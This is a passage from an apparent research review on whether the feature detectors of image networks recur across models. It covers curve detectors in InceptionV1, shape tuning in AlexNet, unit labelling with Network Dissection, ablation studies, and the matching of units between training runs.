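The team then drew curves from scratch, which let them vary angle and curvature separately. The best drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. These drawings contain no clocks or wheels, so the unit can respond without a familiar object. It also responds to curves with a wide range of radii. Changes in colour and brightness have little effect on its response, whereas a simple stroke filter doesn't respond to black strokes on white.

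Straight edges at the right orientation also produced some response, which makes sense if an edge is thought of as a curve with an infinite radius. A corner excited the unit when one of its arms lined up with part of the preferred curve, and rounding the corner made the response stronger. So the unit has a graded preference for curves over similar shapes.

Barely perceptible changes in a drawing's angle or curvature could shift a curve detector's activation by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors "fragile and non-robust" and saw the same problem in edge detectors as early as the second layer. Comparisons of units between networks should therefore use many closely spaced drawings, because a handful could give a misleading picture of what a unit responds to.

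The ten units cover the orientations unevenly, with two large gaps. Units that respond to two orientations partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports more curve detectors in the gaps, each spread over several units. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats all of the detectors as slices of one larger feature.

### How earlier units build a curve detector

Because 3b is an early layer, the team could follow the construction of a curve detector from the pixels:

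1. Units in the first layers respond to edges at particular angles.
2. Later units combine these edges into short, rough lines.
3. The rough lines feed proper line detectors and early curve detectors.
4. A curve detector in 3b combines the lines and early curves that lie along its preferred arc.

Olah and colleagues show the last step in the weights from an early curve detector to one in 3b. These weights form a 5 by 5 grid, with one weight for each position of the early curve. If both units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. An early curve at any position with a positive weight raises the activation of the later unit. A complete arc raises it most because it supplies an early curve at all of these positions. If the units prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

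The negative weights probably correct a fault in the early detectors, which respond weakly to arcs turned by 180 degrees. Suppose an early "up" unit gives 10 for an upward arc and 3 for a downward one, and a "down" unit does the reverse. A later unit could add the first and subtract the second:

```
upward arc:    10 − 3 =  7
downward arc:   3 − 10 = −7, which the ReLU turns into 0
```

The curve detectors in 3b do lack this unwanted second response. Their weights follow the same pattern, rotated to match each detector's orientation, so an explanation of one detector largely applies to the others.

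A unit's role also depends on how it affects later layers. Olah and colleagues report that units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors as expected. But responding to drawn curves is not enough to show that a unit's role is to detect curves. One unit in the next layer, 4a, detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The photographs that excite it show this, but without them it looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with some confusing extra responses.

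Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their explanation by building a copy, setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. They followed the steps above, without training. Olah (2020), in the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, says the copy covers hundreds of neurons in five layers. It has around 50,000 weights. Its responses to drawn curves approximated those of the original units across a range of angles and radii, though it performed less well on colour and texture.

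The copy shows that the proposed method is enough to detect curves, but InceptionV1 may also use something else. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose purpose they don't understand. The copy also gives researchers studying universality a specific arrangement of weights to look for in other networks.

### Similar units in other photograph networks

There is much less evidence that curve detectors recur across networks than that they exist in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues published pictures of curve detectors from the convolutional networks AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also reported finding such low-level features in networks trained on Places365 and, repeatedly, in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. Cammarata's team wrote that every vision model they had explored in detail had curve-detecting units.

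Olah and colleagues also showed high-low frequency detectors in the same four networks. Each of these units responds to fine detail on one side of its patch of the image and a smooth area on the other. They also come in families that cover different orientations. They seem to help the network find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background, and boundary detectors in later layers use them.

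The researchers did not expect to find high-low frequency detectors and were confused by them at first. The recurrence of these detectors is therefore somewhat more persuasive than that of curve detectors, since a person who expects curves may be too quick to see them in a picture. But high-low frequency detectors are useful because photographs contain blur. MNIST digits have a blank background, so these detectors may not be useful in a digit network. If so, they could recur across photograph networks and still be absent from digit networks.

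Olah and colleagues were right to call this evidence anecdotal. They didn't say how many networks they searched or how many curve detectors they found in each, and they didn't report giving units from the other networks the tests that 3b:379 passed. A picture of a curve from ResNetV2-50 is evidence of about the same strength as the early evidence for stroke detectors in digit networks.

The optimised images for curve detectors contain short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata's team saw this "combing" in many models, including some trained on Places365. This strengthens the case that the detectors are similar across models, because there would be no obvious reason for units to share this detail if they merely responded to many of the same photographs. The team did not favour any one explanation. Combing may arise because many curved objects, such as wheels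 and clock faces, have spokes or marks at right angles to the rim, or it may be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. Digit networks could help to distinguish between these explanations, since handwritten digits have no spokes.

The team planned a proper comparison of models as the third of three articles on curve detectors, after one on how the units behave and one on their circuits. Distill lists nine articles in the series, including the first two on curve detectors, but not the comparison, which seems never to have appeared. In the 2020 talk, Olah listed as an open question how far the same features form across models.

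### AlexNet and the shapes from monkey experiments

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) had earlier tested AlexNet much more systematically in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They used 362 images from experiments on macaque monkeys that studied V4, a middle stage of the visual system where many neurons respond to the curvature of an object's boundary. The images show 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations each, in white on black like MNIST digits.

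Because a convolutional layer repeats the same weights at every position, the researchers measured each convolutional unit only at the centre of the image. Together with the fully connected layers, this gave them 22,096 units. They fitted each unit's responses with a model that multiplies two bell curves:

```
response ∝ exp(−(c − μc)² / 2σc²) × exp(−(a − μa)² / 2σa²)
```

Here c is the curvature at a point on the boundary, from −1 for sharply concave to 1 for sharply convex, and a is the direction of that point from the centre of the shape. The unit's preferred values of c and a are μc and μa, and its tolerances are σc and σa. For example, a unit might respond most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left. If the model describes a unit well, its predictions correlate closely with the unit's responses to the shapes.

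Many units in the trained network had a good fit, and the best reached correlations of almost 0.8. Pospisil and colleagues compared these results with two null baselines. For the first, they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, which gave correlations below 0.07 for 99 per cent of units, whereas 99 per cent were above 0.07 in the original data. The second was an untrained AlexNet with random weights. About 14 per cent of its units had correlations above 0.5, though none reached the upper range of the trained network. A moderate fit can therefore arise without learning, and only the better fits are good evidence of a learned shape preference.

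A model can fit a unit's responses well but misidentify the feature that drives them. For unit 113 in the second convolutional layer, the fit had a correlation of 0.78 and indicated a preference for a sharp point at the upper left. But when the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded strongly, and its ranking of the shapes was almost unrelated to the earlier one. In photographs, it responded best to lines at a particular angle. It had seemed to prefer pointed shapes because they have long edges at that angle.

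Even in a convolutional network, where moving a shape moves the whole map of responses with it, the preferences of a unit at one position in the map can change as shapes move within the patch it receives. Pospisil and colleagues found that preferences became more stable in later layers, but the typical unit matched or approached the stability of the V4 neurons only from the fifth convolutional layer onwards. Units in the untrained network were much less stable, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

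The researchers then used photographs to examine the ten best-matching units in each layer from the second convolutional layer onwards. In the third to fifth convolutional layers, many of these units responded to parts of object boundaries. One responded most strongly to the lower border of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolf ears and steeples. Several responded to whole circles, including one specific to vehicle wheels.

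For the best-matching units in the second to fourth convolutional layers, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best drawn shape. In the output layer, it produced more than eight times the response. The researchers think that units in the fully connected layers respond to texture, colour and other properties of their preferred objects as well as shape. Tests with drawn shapes can therefore show which shapes a late unit prefers but miss most of what it responds to.

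The reviewers at the journal eLife considered the work well done but disagreed about its value. They objected that the result was unsurprising because natural images had shaped both the monkeys' visual system and AlexNet, and that the study revealed no new principles and resolved no controversies. Pospisil and colleagues replied that the monkeys had grown up in an animal colony and had never seen ImageNet photographs, and that the brain differs greatly from AlexNet. They conceded that only a minority of units matched once they considered stability, photographs and response strength together.

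The reviewers partly assume what a study of universality has to test. Natural images may plausibly lead different systems to similar detectors, but that doesn't mean individual units will match. A more important limit for our question is that the study covers only AlexNet. The study's model also describes where a curve lies relative to the centre of a shape, which Cammarata's team did not test in InceptionV1. In both studies, some units responded to curved boundaries, but these results can't establish that the two networks contain the same detectors.

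A network can have shape-sensitive units and still judge shapes poorly. In *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues (2025) gave five photograph classifiers puzzles with six drawings, one of which broke a geometric rule. The network's answer was the drawing whose activations were least similar to the others'. With final-layer activations, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) was right 38 per cent of the time. Guessing would give about 17 per cent, and children aged three to six had scored 63 per cent in an earlier study. The test used whole layers, so it isn't evidence against the curve detectors themselves, but it suggests that later layers make limited use of shape.

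### Curves and stripes in vision transformers

The networks above are all convolutional, so transformers are a better test of whether curve detectors depend on the architecture. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in the second layer of a transformer trained on labelled photographs. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that carry out dictionary learning, so a curve detector in this study is a learned direction and need not be a single unit.

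The researchers drew images with a curve in every patch, varying the angle and curvature, and recorded each detector's highest activation at each angle. Each detector responded around a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle, much as in InceptionV1. They also found that line features at different angles combine to form curve detectors. They saw similar circuits in two transformers trained in other ways, CLIP (trained to match images with captions) and DINOv2 (trained without labels).

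This is encouraging for universality, but the test was less demanding than those on 3b:379. Taking the highest activation over all curvatures shows which angle a detector prefers, but not whether it prefers a curve to a nearly straight line. The detectors may also work on a different scale from InceptionV1's. Early features in these transformers mostly describe what is inside a single patch. One feature, for example, responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner lies within one patch. The patches in this transformer are 16 pixels wide, whereas some of InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels. The detectors may be analogous, but they probably don't detect the same curves.

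In this study, the researchers and 16 volunteers with no expertise in the field rated examples of single units and autoencoder features without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the units in every layer. A search through single units might therefore have missed the curve detectors.

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, did test single units in a transformer, but with gratings instead of curves. A grating is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes. They used 36 angles, along with several stripe widths and positions, and calculated how strongly each unit preferred one angle:

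```
selectivity = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)
```

Here r(θ) is the unit's response at angle θ, minus its lowest response at any angle. We can picture each response as an arrow of length r(θ) that points at twice the angle of the stripes. The angle is doubled because stripes look the same after a turn of 180 degrees. If the arrows are laid end to end, the score is the distance from the start of the first arrow to the tip of the last, divided by the total length of the arrows. A unit that responds at only one angle scores 1. A unit that responds equally at two perpendicular angles, and at no others, scores 0 because its two arrows point in opposite directions and cancel.

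Mohan and colleagues counted a unit as selective if its score was unusually high compared with scores after they shuffled the angles. This test is fairly lenient because most units, even in an untrained network, probably respond similarly to gratings at similar angles, and shuffling destroys that smoothness. The researchers also made a more informative, direct comparison with an untrained network for the MLP neurons of OpenCLIP, a transformer trained on images and captions. Training increased the share of selective units in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep layers.

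So training produces more orientation-selective units in at least one transformer, which weakens the idea that such units depend on a convolutional design. But these units are closer to a digit network's stroke detectors than to curve detectors, since gratings contain no curves. Mohan and colleagues also averaged each unit's response over all patches, so their scores don't show whether a unit responds to the same orientation everywhere in the image. Neither transformer study tested whether any single unit responds to curves as 3b:379 does.

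## Labelling units and switching them off

Cammarata's team studied ten units in detail, but a photograph network has thousands. Automatic labelling and ablation are quicker ways to study many units. Automatic labelling compares a unit's activations with labelled images and names the unit after the concept that fits best. Ablation switches a unit off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measures how the network's output changes. A claim about a unit's role needs both a label, which describes what the unit responds to, and an ablation, which shows how that response affects the output.

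### Scoring a unit against labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a labelling method for convolutional networks that many later studies build on. They combined several image collections into one, called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts. The concepts are scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, and most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears. The method has three steps:

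1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. The positions above that value, scaled up to the size of the image, are the unit's active region.
3. Compare the active region with the labelled region for each concept, over all the images together.

The score is the intersection of the two regions divided by their union, or IoU:

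```
IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region
```

If the images have a million pixels in total, the unit's active region covers 5,000 of them. If 20,000 pixels show wheels and 1,500 of these are in the active region, the score is 1,500 / (5,000 + 20,000 − 1,500), or about 0.064. A unit active at random places would overlap with about 100 wheel pixels and score 0.004.

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best score was above 0.04, so the unit in this example would count as a wheel detector. But 70 per cent of its active region is not on wheels, and it misses more than 90 per cent of the wheel pixels. The cut-off is therefore lenient, although they report that using other cut-offs did not change the ranking of networks.

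Broden has no category for strokes, curves or loops, so the method can't count the units we are most interested in. It labels them as something else or leaves them unlabelled. For example, it labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". That unit may well be the kind of line detector we are looking for.

### Detectors by layer, architecture and task

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the units of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same project, sorted the units that people could describe by kind:

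| Kind of unit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part of an object | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Describable units / all units | 57 / 96 | 126 / 256 | 247 / 384 | 258 / 384 | 194 / 256 |

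Most of the describable units in the first layer respond to colours. MNIST digits are greyscale, so a digit network can't form these units. Any edge detectors in the first layer are presumably among the 19 texture units.

The automatic labels were least reliable in the early layers, where we would expect to find strokes. Raters accepted 71 per cent of the labels in the fifth layer but only 37 per cent in the first. Bau and colleagues attribute the lower figure to Broden's limited vocabulary for simple patterns.

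In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised method to VGG-16, trained on 365 kinds of scene. They used the top 1 per cent of positions instead of the top 0.5 per cent, and a second network marked the concepts in the images. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25).

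The number of distinct concepts also depended on the architecture. Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared last convolutional layers and found the most distinct concepts in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. These layers differ in size, and VGG had the most distinct concepts per unit. Tripling the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer also produced detectors for many more distinct concepts, so part of the ranking may reflect layer size.

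Training on scenes produced more detectors than training on ImageNet, possibly because recognising a kitchen or a street involves recognising several objects. The researchers also examined a dozen networks that had learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that had learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

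Networks therefore seem to form detectors suited to their images and task, so it's plausible that a digit network would form stroke detectors and a photograph network would form something else. Three AlexNets retrained from new random weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the outcome isn't arbitrary, but similar totals don't show that the same concepts recurred.

When Zhou, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the fifth layer kept their label. When they fine-tuned a scene network on ImageNet, 135 did. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed in the ImageNet network, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. This suggests that a unit's simple visual preference can survive when its label changes, so labels may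 understate how much carries over. But because the networks were fine-tuned, these units didn't have to form from scratch on the new images.

### The rotation test

Szegedy and colleagues reported that random directions look as meaningful as single units. If that is true in general, replacing all the units in a layer with random mixtures of them should leave about as many detectors as before. Bau and colleagues tried this on the fifth layer of AlexNet, trained on Places205.

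They treated the activations of the layer's 256 units as a point in a space with 256 axes and rotated the axes at random. This produced 256 new directions, all perpendicular to each other, each a weighted sum of all the units with a typical weight of about 1/16. They then scored every direction against Broden as if it were a unit. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. With partial rotations, this number fell gradually as the rotation increased.

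The rotation loses no information. If f is the network up to the fifth layer, g is the rest and Q is the rotation, then

```
g(QᵀQ f(x)) = g(f(x))
```

because Qᵀ undoes Q. The rotated network gives the same answers with far fewer recognisable detectors. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They reset and retrained the layers above the rotation, and accuracy reached 51.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent without rotation. They repeated the detector count ten times each for AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet, and it fell in both.

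This is strong evidence against the claim that random directions are as meaningful as units, at least in this layer and for these concepts. It also helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues concluded otherwise. They looked only at top images, and a random direction can have top images that resemble each other without tracking a concept well. For example, one rotated direction had top images that consistently showed heads, but it overlapped with heads across the whole dataset less than the best single unit did.

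One likely reason that units match concepts better than random directions do is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the network's own axes matter to its calculations in a way that random axes don't. But the test compares units only with random directions. A carefully chosen direction might match a concept better than any unit, as we would expect under superposition. The researchers also found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily. So the advantage of single units may depend on how a network is trained.

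Bau and colleagues did not test a digit network. Someone could run the same test on MNIST, but would first have to mark the strokes, curves and loops in the digits.

### Misses and false alarms

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers have used the word "detector" too loosely. They recorded more than 5,000 units in the last three hidden layers of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, using the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly.

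Their main example is unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer. Judged by the 60 images that activate it most, it would be labelled a monarch detector, since 59 of them show monarch butterflies. But a threshold that admits only those 60 images misses 95 per cent of the dataset's 1,241 monarchs, and the unit doesn't respond at all to 72 of them. When the researchers lowered the threshold to the point that best separated monarchs from other images, more than 99 per cent of the images above it were false alarms.

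That last figure makes the unit look less selective than it is, because fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the images are monarchs. A unit that responded to 90 per cent of monarchs and only 1 per cent of everything else would respond to 1,117 monarchs and about 7,200 other images, so 87 per cent of its responses would be wrong. At the best threshold for unit 1199, the percentage of monarchs it responds to is 82 points higher than the percentage of other images, so it responds to at least 82 per cent of monarchs and at most 18 per cent of other images.

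We can compare this with unit 150 in VGG-16, which Bau and colleagues presented as a success in 2020. It responds to airplanes, although the network had learned only to classify scenes. When they used it to pick out airplanes in ImageNet, its balanced accuracy was 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other images below it. The monarch unit scores 91 per cent by the same measure. The tests aren't equally hard, since the airplane unit came from a network trained on different photographs, but much of the disagreement is evidently about what to call a unit this good. Gale and colleagues themselves say that how selective a unit must be is a matter of terminology.

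Their evidence on buses is harder to answer. They took units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors and ranked 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them of buses, by each unit's activation. For the best VGG-16 unit, 53 of the top 100 images were buses, a high share for such a rare class. The GoogLeNet unit with the highest overlap score for buses among those trained on ImageNet had none in its top 100. A few of those photographs may contain a bus and have another label, but this is unlikely to explain a count of zero. The unit's label seems to be wrong, or at least to hold only for Broden's images.

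The researchers also generated images that strongly activated each unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3 per cent of the units in the fifth convolutional layer. However, the researchers had told them to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfect curve detector would have counted as a failure.

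The objection has a more general limit, because Gale and colleagues measured selectivity for classes. A detector for diagonal strokes should respond to many 2s and 7s and to some 4s, so it would be a poor detector of any one digit even if it detected the strokes very well. Studies of digit networks should therefore count misses and false alarms for the stroke itself, which the studies based on top images did not do.

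### Labelling methods since 2025

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores that researchers use to judge labels. They give the example of a unit that responds to dogs and cats. Its top images all show pets, which are also animals, so "pet" and "animal" score equally well on those images. IoU is lower for "animal" because that label also covers many images that don't activate the unit.

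To test this systematically, they took correct labels and either deleted half of the marked examples at random or added as many wrong ones. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 scores passed, including IoU. This supports Network Dissection's choice of score, but not its low cut-off or its vocabulary. One score that failed the test was the share of top images that fit the label. Balanced accuracy, as Bau and colleagues used it for the airplane unit, also failed, because it hardly changes when the label for a rare concept is too narrow. The airplane and monarch units might therefore respond to wider categories than their labels without much effect on that score.

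If a unit responds only to diagonal strokes, the labels "stroke" and "diagonal stroke" both fit all of its top images. Determining which label is right requires testing the unit on images of other strokes.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports the opposite error. Many of its learned directions scored below 0.04 and so didn't count as detectors, but on inspection each detected a single concept. So counts based on this cut-off can be too low as well as too high.

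Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) extended the results on layers to vision transformers in *From Colors to Classes*. They labelled the 768 units at the end of every block in four 12-block transformers. They used CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to measure how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image, then gives each unit the word that best fits the images that activate it most. This method doesn't need images with marked regions.

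Colours dominated the first layers, textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the later ones. A ResNet showed much the same order, so this progression doesn't depend on a convolutional design. In one transformer, 19 first-layer units had the label "green".

These results are less certain than they look. The researchers kept only labels with above-average scores for their layer, which left about 320 units per layer. The study therefore can't show whether some layers are easier to label than others. CLIP-Dissect also chooses labels using a score that passed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues only under some settings. None of the nine word categories covered lines, curves or other simple shapes. The study shows that the general order of features recurs in transformers, but it doesn't show that stroke or curve detectors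 do.

Some newer methods try to test labels as well as propose them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) generates new images from a proposed label and checks whether the unit responds to them, much as Cammarata's team did by hand with drawn curves. This is a clear improvement on relying on a unit's top images, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based only on generated images favour labels that are too narrow. For example, if a unit responds to every curve, images of upward curves will activate it and seem to confirm the label "upward curve".

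Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, are still hard to label. *LINE* (2026) improves a unit's label over several rounds, but lists as a limitation that its search may follow only one of the things that activate a polysemantic unit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) labels features from sparse autoencoders as well as ResNet channels. Labelling the autoencoder features avoids the assumption that each feature has its own unit.

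### Switching off class-selective units

A perfectly labelled unit might still do nothing useful. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. They used three networks:

- a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST
- an 11-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes
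- a 50-layer ResNet, trained on ImageNet

They measured how strongly each unit preferred one class:

```
selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)
```

Here m is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and r is its average for all other classes. A unit with an average activation of 9 for images of 7s and 1 for images of other digits scores 0.8. The researchers then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

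On MNIST, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by deleting it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that effect came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, deleting selective units did no more harm than deleting others.

*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), a summary for general readers, concludes that easily interpretable neurons are no more important than confusing ones. This claim is broader than the experiments support. A unit that detects vertical strokes is easy to interpret, but it has low class selectivity because several digits contain vertical strokes. The original paper states that it did not measure selectivity for features. The negative correlation in early layers may even be a sign of useful feature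 detectors, since a unit that detects edges would help the network recognise every class without being selective for any one of them.

Morcos and colleagues also compared networks that had learned real patterns with networks that had memorised their training images. They forced memorisation by shuffling some of the labels, so that a network could get those images right only by remembering them. As they deleted more units, accuracy on the training images fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, all trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood deletions better than the five that did worst.

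Their explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a deletion is more likely to remove something the network needs. This complicates comparisons between networks. If two digit networks formed the same stroke detector, deleting it might do more damage in the one that had memorised more.

### Damage to one class

Overall accuracy can hide a unit's effect on a single class. If every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies. Losing 23 percentage points on one class then lowers overall accuracy by 2.3 points in a digit network, which has 10 classes, but by only about 0.06 points (23/365) in a network with 365 classes.

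Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, deleted individual units from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Deleting a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. They confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that class-selective units matter little for overall accuracy. They also found that deleting more selective units lowered accuracy more on the worst-affected class.

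The worst-affected of 365 classes will always show some damage by chance, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues deleted random directions in the rotated layer for comparison. Deleting a unit damaged its worst-affected class more than deleting a random direction did. The rotation test had shown that units match concepts better than random directions do, and this result shows that their effects are also more specialised.

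A unit's label also helps to predict which class the unit matters most for. The researchers trained five AlexNets from different random weights and used three of them to learn how a unit's overlap with Broden concepts relates to that class. They then predicted the class correctly for 39 per cent of units in the other two networks, whereas random guesses among the 365 classes would almost never be right. This is some evidence that the link between what a unit detects and which class it matters most for carries over to new training runs.

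Bau and colleagues found similar specialisation in VGG-16 in 2020. They tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50 per cent, after they removed units from the last convolutional layer:

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
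| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, trees and houses. According to Feucht and Bau, removing the snow unit alone lowers accuracy on that class by 9 to 10 per cent. The units' labels are sensible, and their effects fit the labels. None of them detects ski resorts specifically, so a test of class selectivity could easily overlook them. In the same study, units that mattered to many classes also tended to match concepts best, as we would expect if the network builds scenes out of shared parts. A stroke detector could have a similar role in a digit network.

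Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, did delete single units in a digit network. It had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and labelled 94.6 per cent of test digits correctly. The effects of removing a first-layer unit varied widely:

| Unit | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Digits affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fell by more than 80 points |
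| 3 | 25.4 | 5 improved by 5.7 points |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Single units matter far more here than in VGG-16, probably because a layer of 20 has few spare units. Unit 12 is the most relevant. The digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 usually contain a long, roughly upright stroke, so the unit may detect upright strokes, which also mattered in the networks of Pearce and colleagues. But Meyes and colleagues didn't test it with strokes, and a unit that responded to a lack of ink at the lower left could have the same effect.

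A small effect is also hard to interpret. Meyes and colleagues found that deleting two units together did more damage than the two separate deletions combined. The units are partly redundant, so a stroke detector could look unimportant only because another unit detects nearly the same stroke. The damage also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues did more damage by fixing units at their average activation than by setting them to zero.

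## Matching units between training runs of one architecture

When Meyes and colleagues deleted one unit from their digit network, the network lost most of its ability to recognise 1, 4, 7 and 9. That unit came from a single training run. A second run from different random weights might produce a near copy of it, spread its role over two units, or produce nothing like it. If a detector seldom reappears even when the architecture and training images stay the same, it is unlikely to appear in a network trained on other images.

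### Correlation and three matching rules

To compare units, researchers show both networks the same probe images and record each unit's activation for every image. They then calculate the correlation between a unit in one network and a unit in the other:

```
r = mean[(x − mean x)(y − mean y)] / (sd x × sd y)
```

Here x and y are the two units' activations on the same image, and sd is the standard deviation, which measures how much a unit's activation varies. The correlation is 1 if the activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by three doesn't change its correlations, which is useful because later weights can cancel a difference in scale.

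The correlation between two units is measured only on the probe images, so units that detect different features can still correlate strongly if those features usually occur together in those images.

Suppose two networks have three units each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

There are three common rules for pairing the units:

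- **Best match** pairs each A unit with the B unit that correlates with it most. A1 and A2 both get B1, and A3 gets B3, for a total of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.1.
- **One-to-one assignment** uses every unit once and maximises the total. The best choice is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.6.
- **Mutual nearest neighbours** keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. A1 and B1 qualify, and so do A3 and B3. A2 drops out because its best match is B1, whose own best match is A1.

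A2 scores 0.8 under best match and 0.3 under one-to-one assignment. If A1 and A2 both detect slanted strokes, the best-match score is high because network B also has a slanted-stroke detector, and the one-to-one score is low because B has only one.

Mutual nearest neighbours need not be similar. A3 and B3 are mutual nearest neighbours with a correlation of 0.4, so either unit's activation accounts for only 16 per cent (0.4²) of the variation in the other's. Researchers call mutual nearest neighbours from separately trained networks Rosetta Neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that the set of pairs stabilises only at about 50,000 probe images.

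Best match has a different weakness: it makes a wide layer look similar to everything, as Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance*. In their example, two small networks have nothing in common, and a third contains a copy of every unit from both. Each small network scores a perfect 1 against the third, although they score 0 against each other.

### Four AlexNets from different random weights

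In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four slightly modified AlexNets on ImageNet to accuracies of 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. They then correlated units in the same layer of different networks over the whole ImageNet validation set.

In every convolutional layer, the best matches ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Some units therefore had an almost exact counterpart in the other network and others had none. On average, agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth:

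| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Pospisil and colleagues found units in AlexNet's third to fifth layers that respond to parts of object boundaries. Units in these layers are the least likely to have counterparts in other training runs, which suggests that shape detectors may not recur reliably. But nobody matched those particular units, so they could be among the minority that recur.

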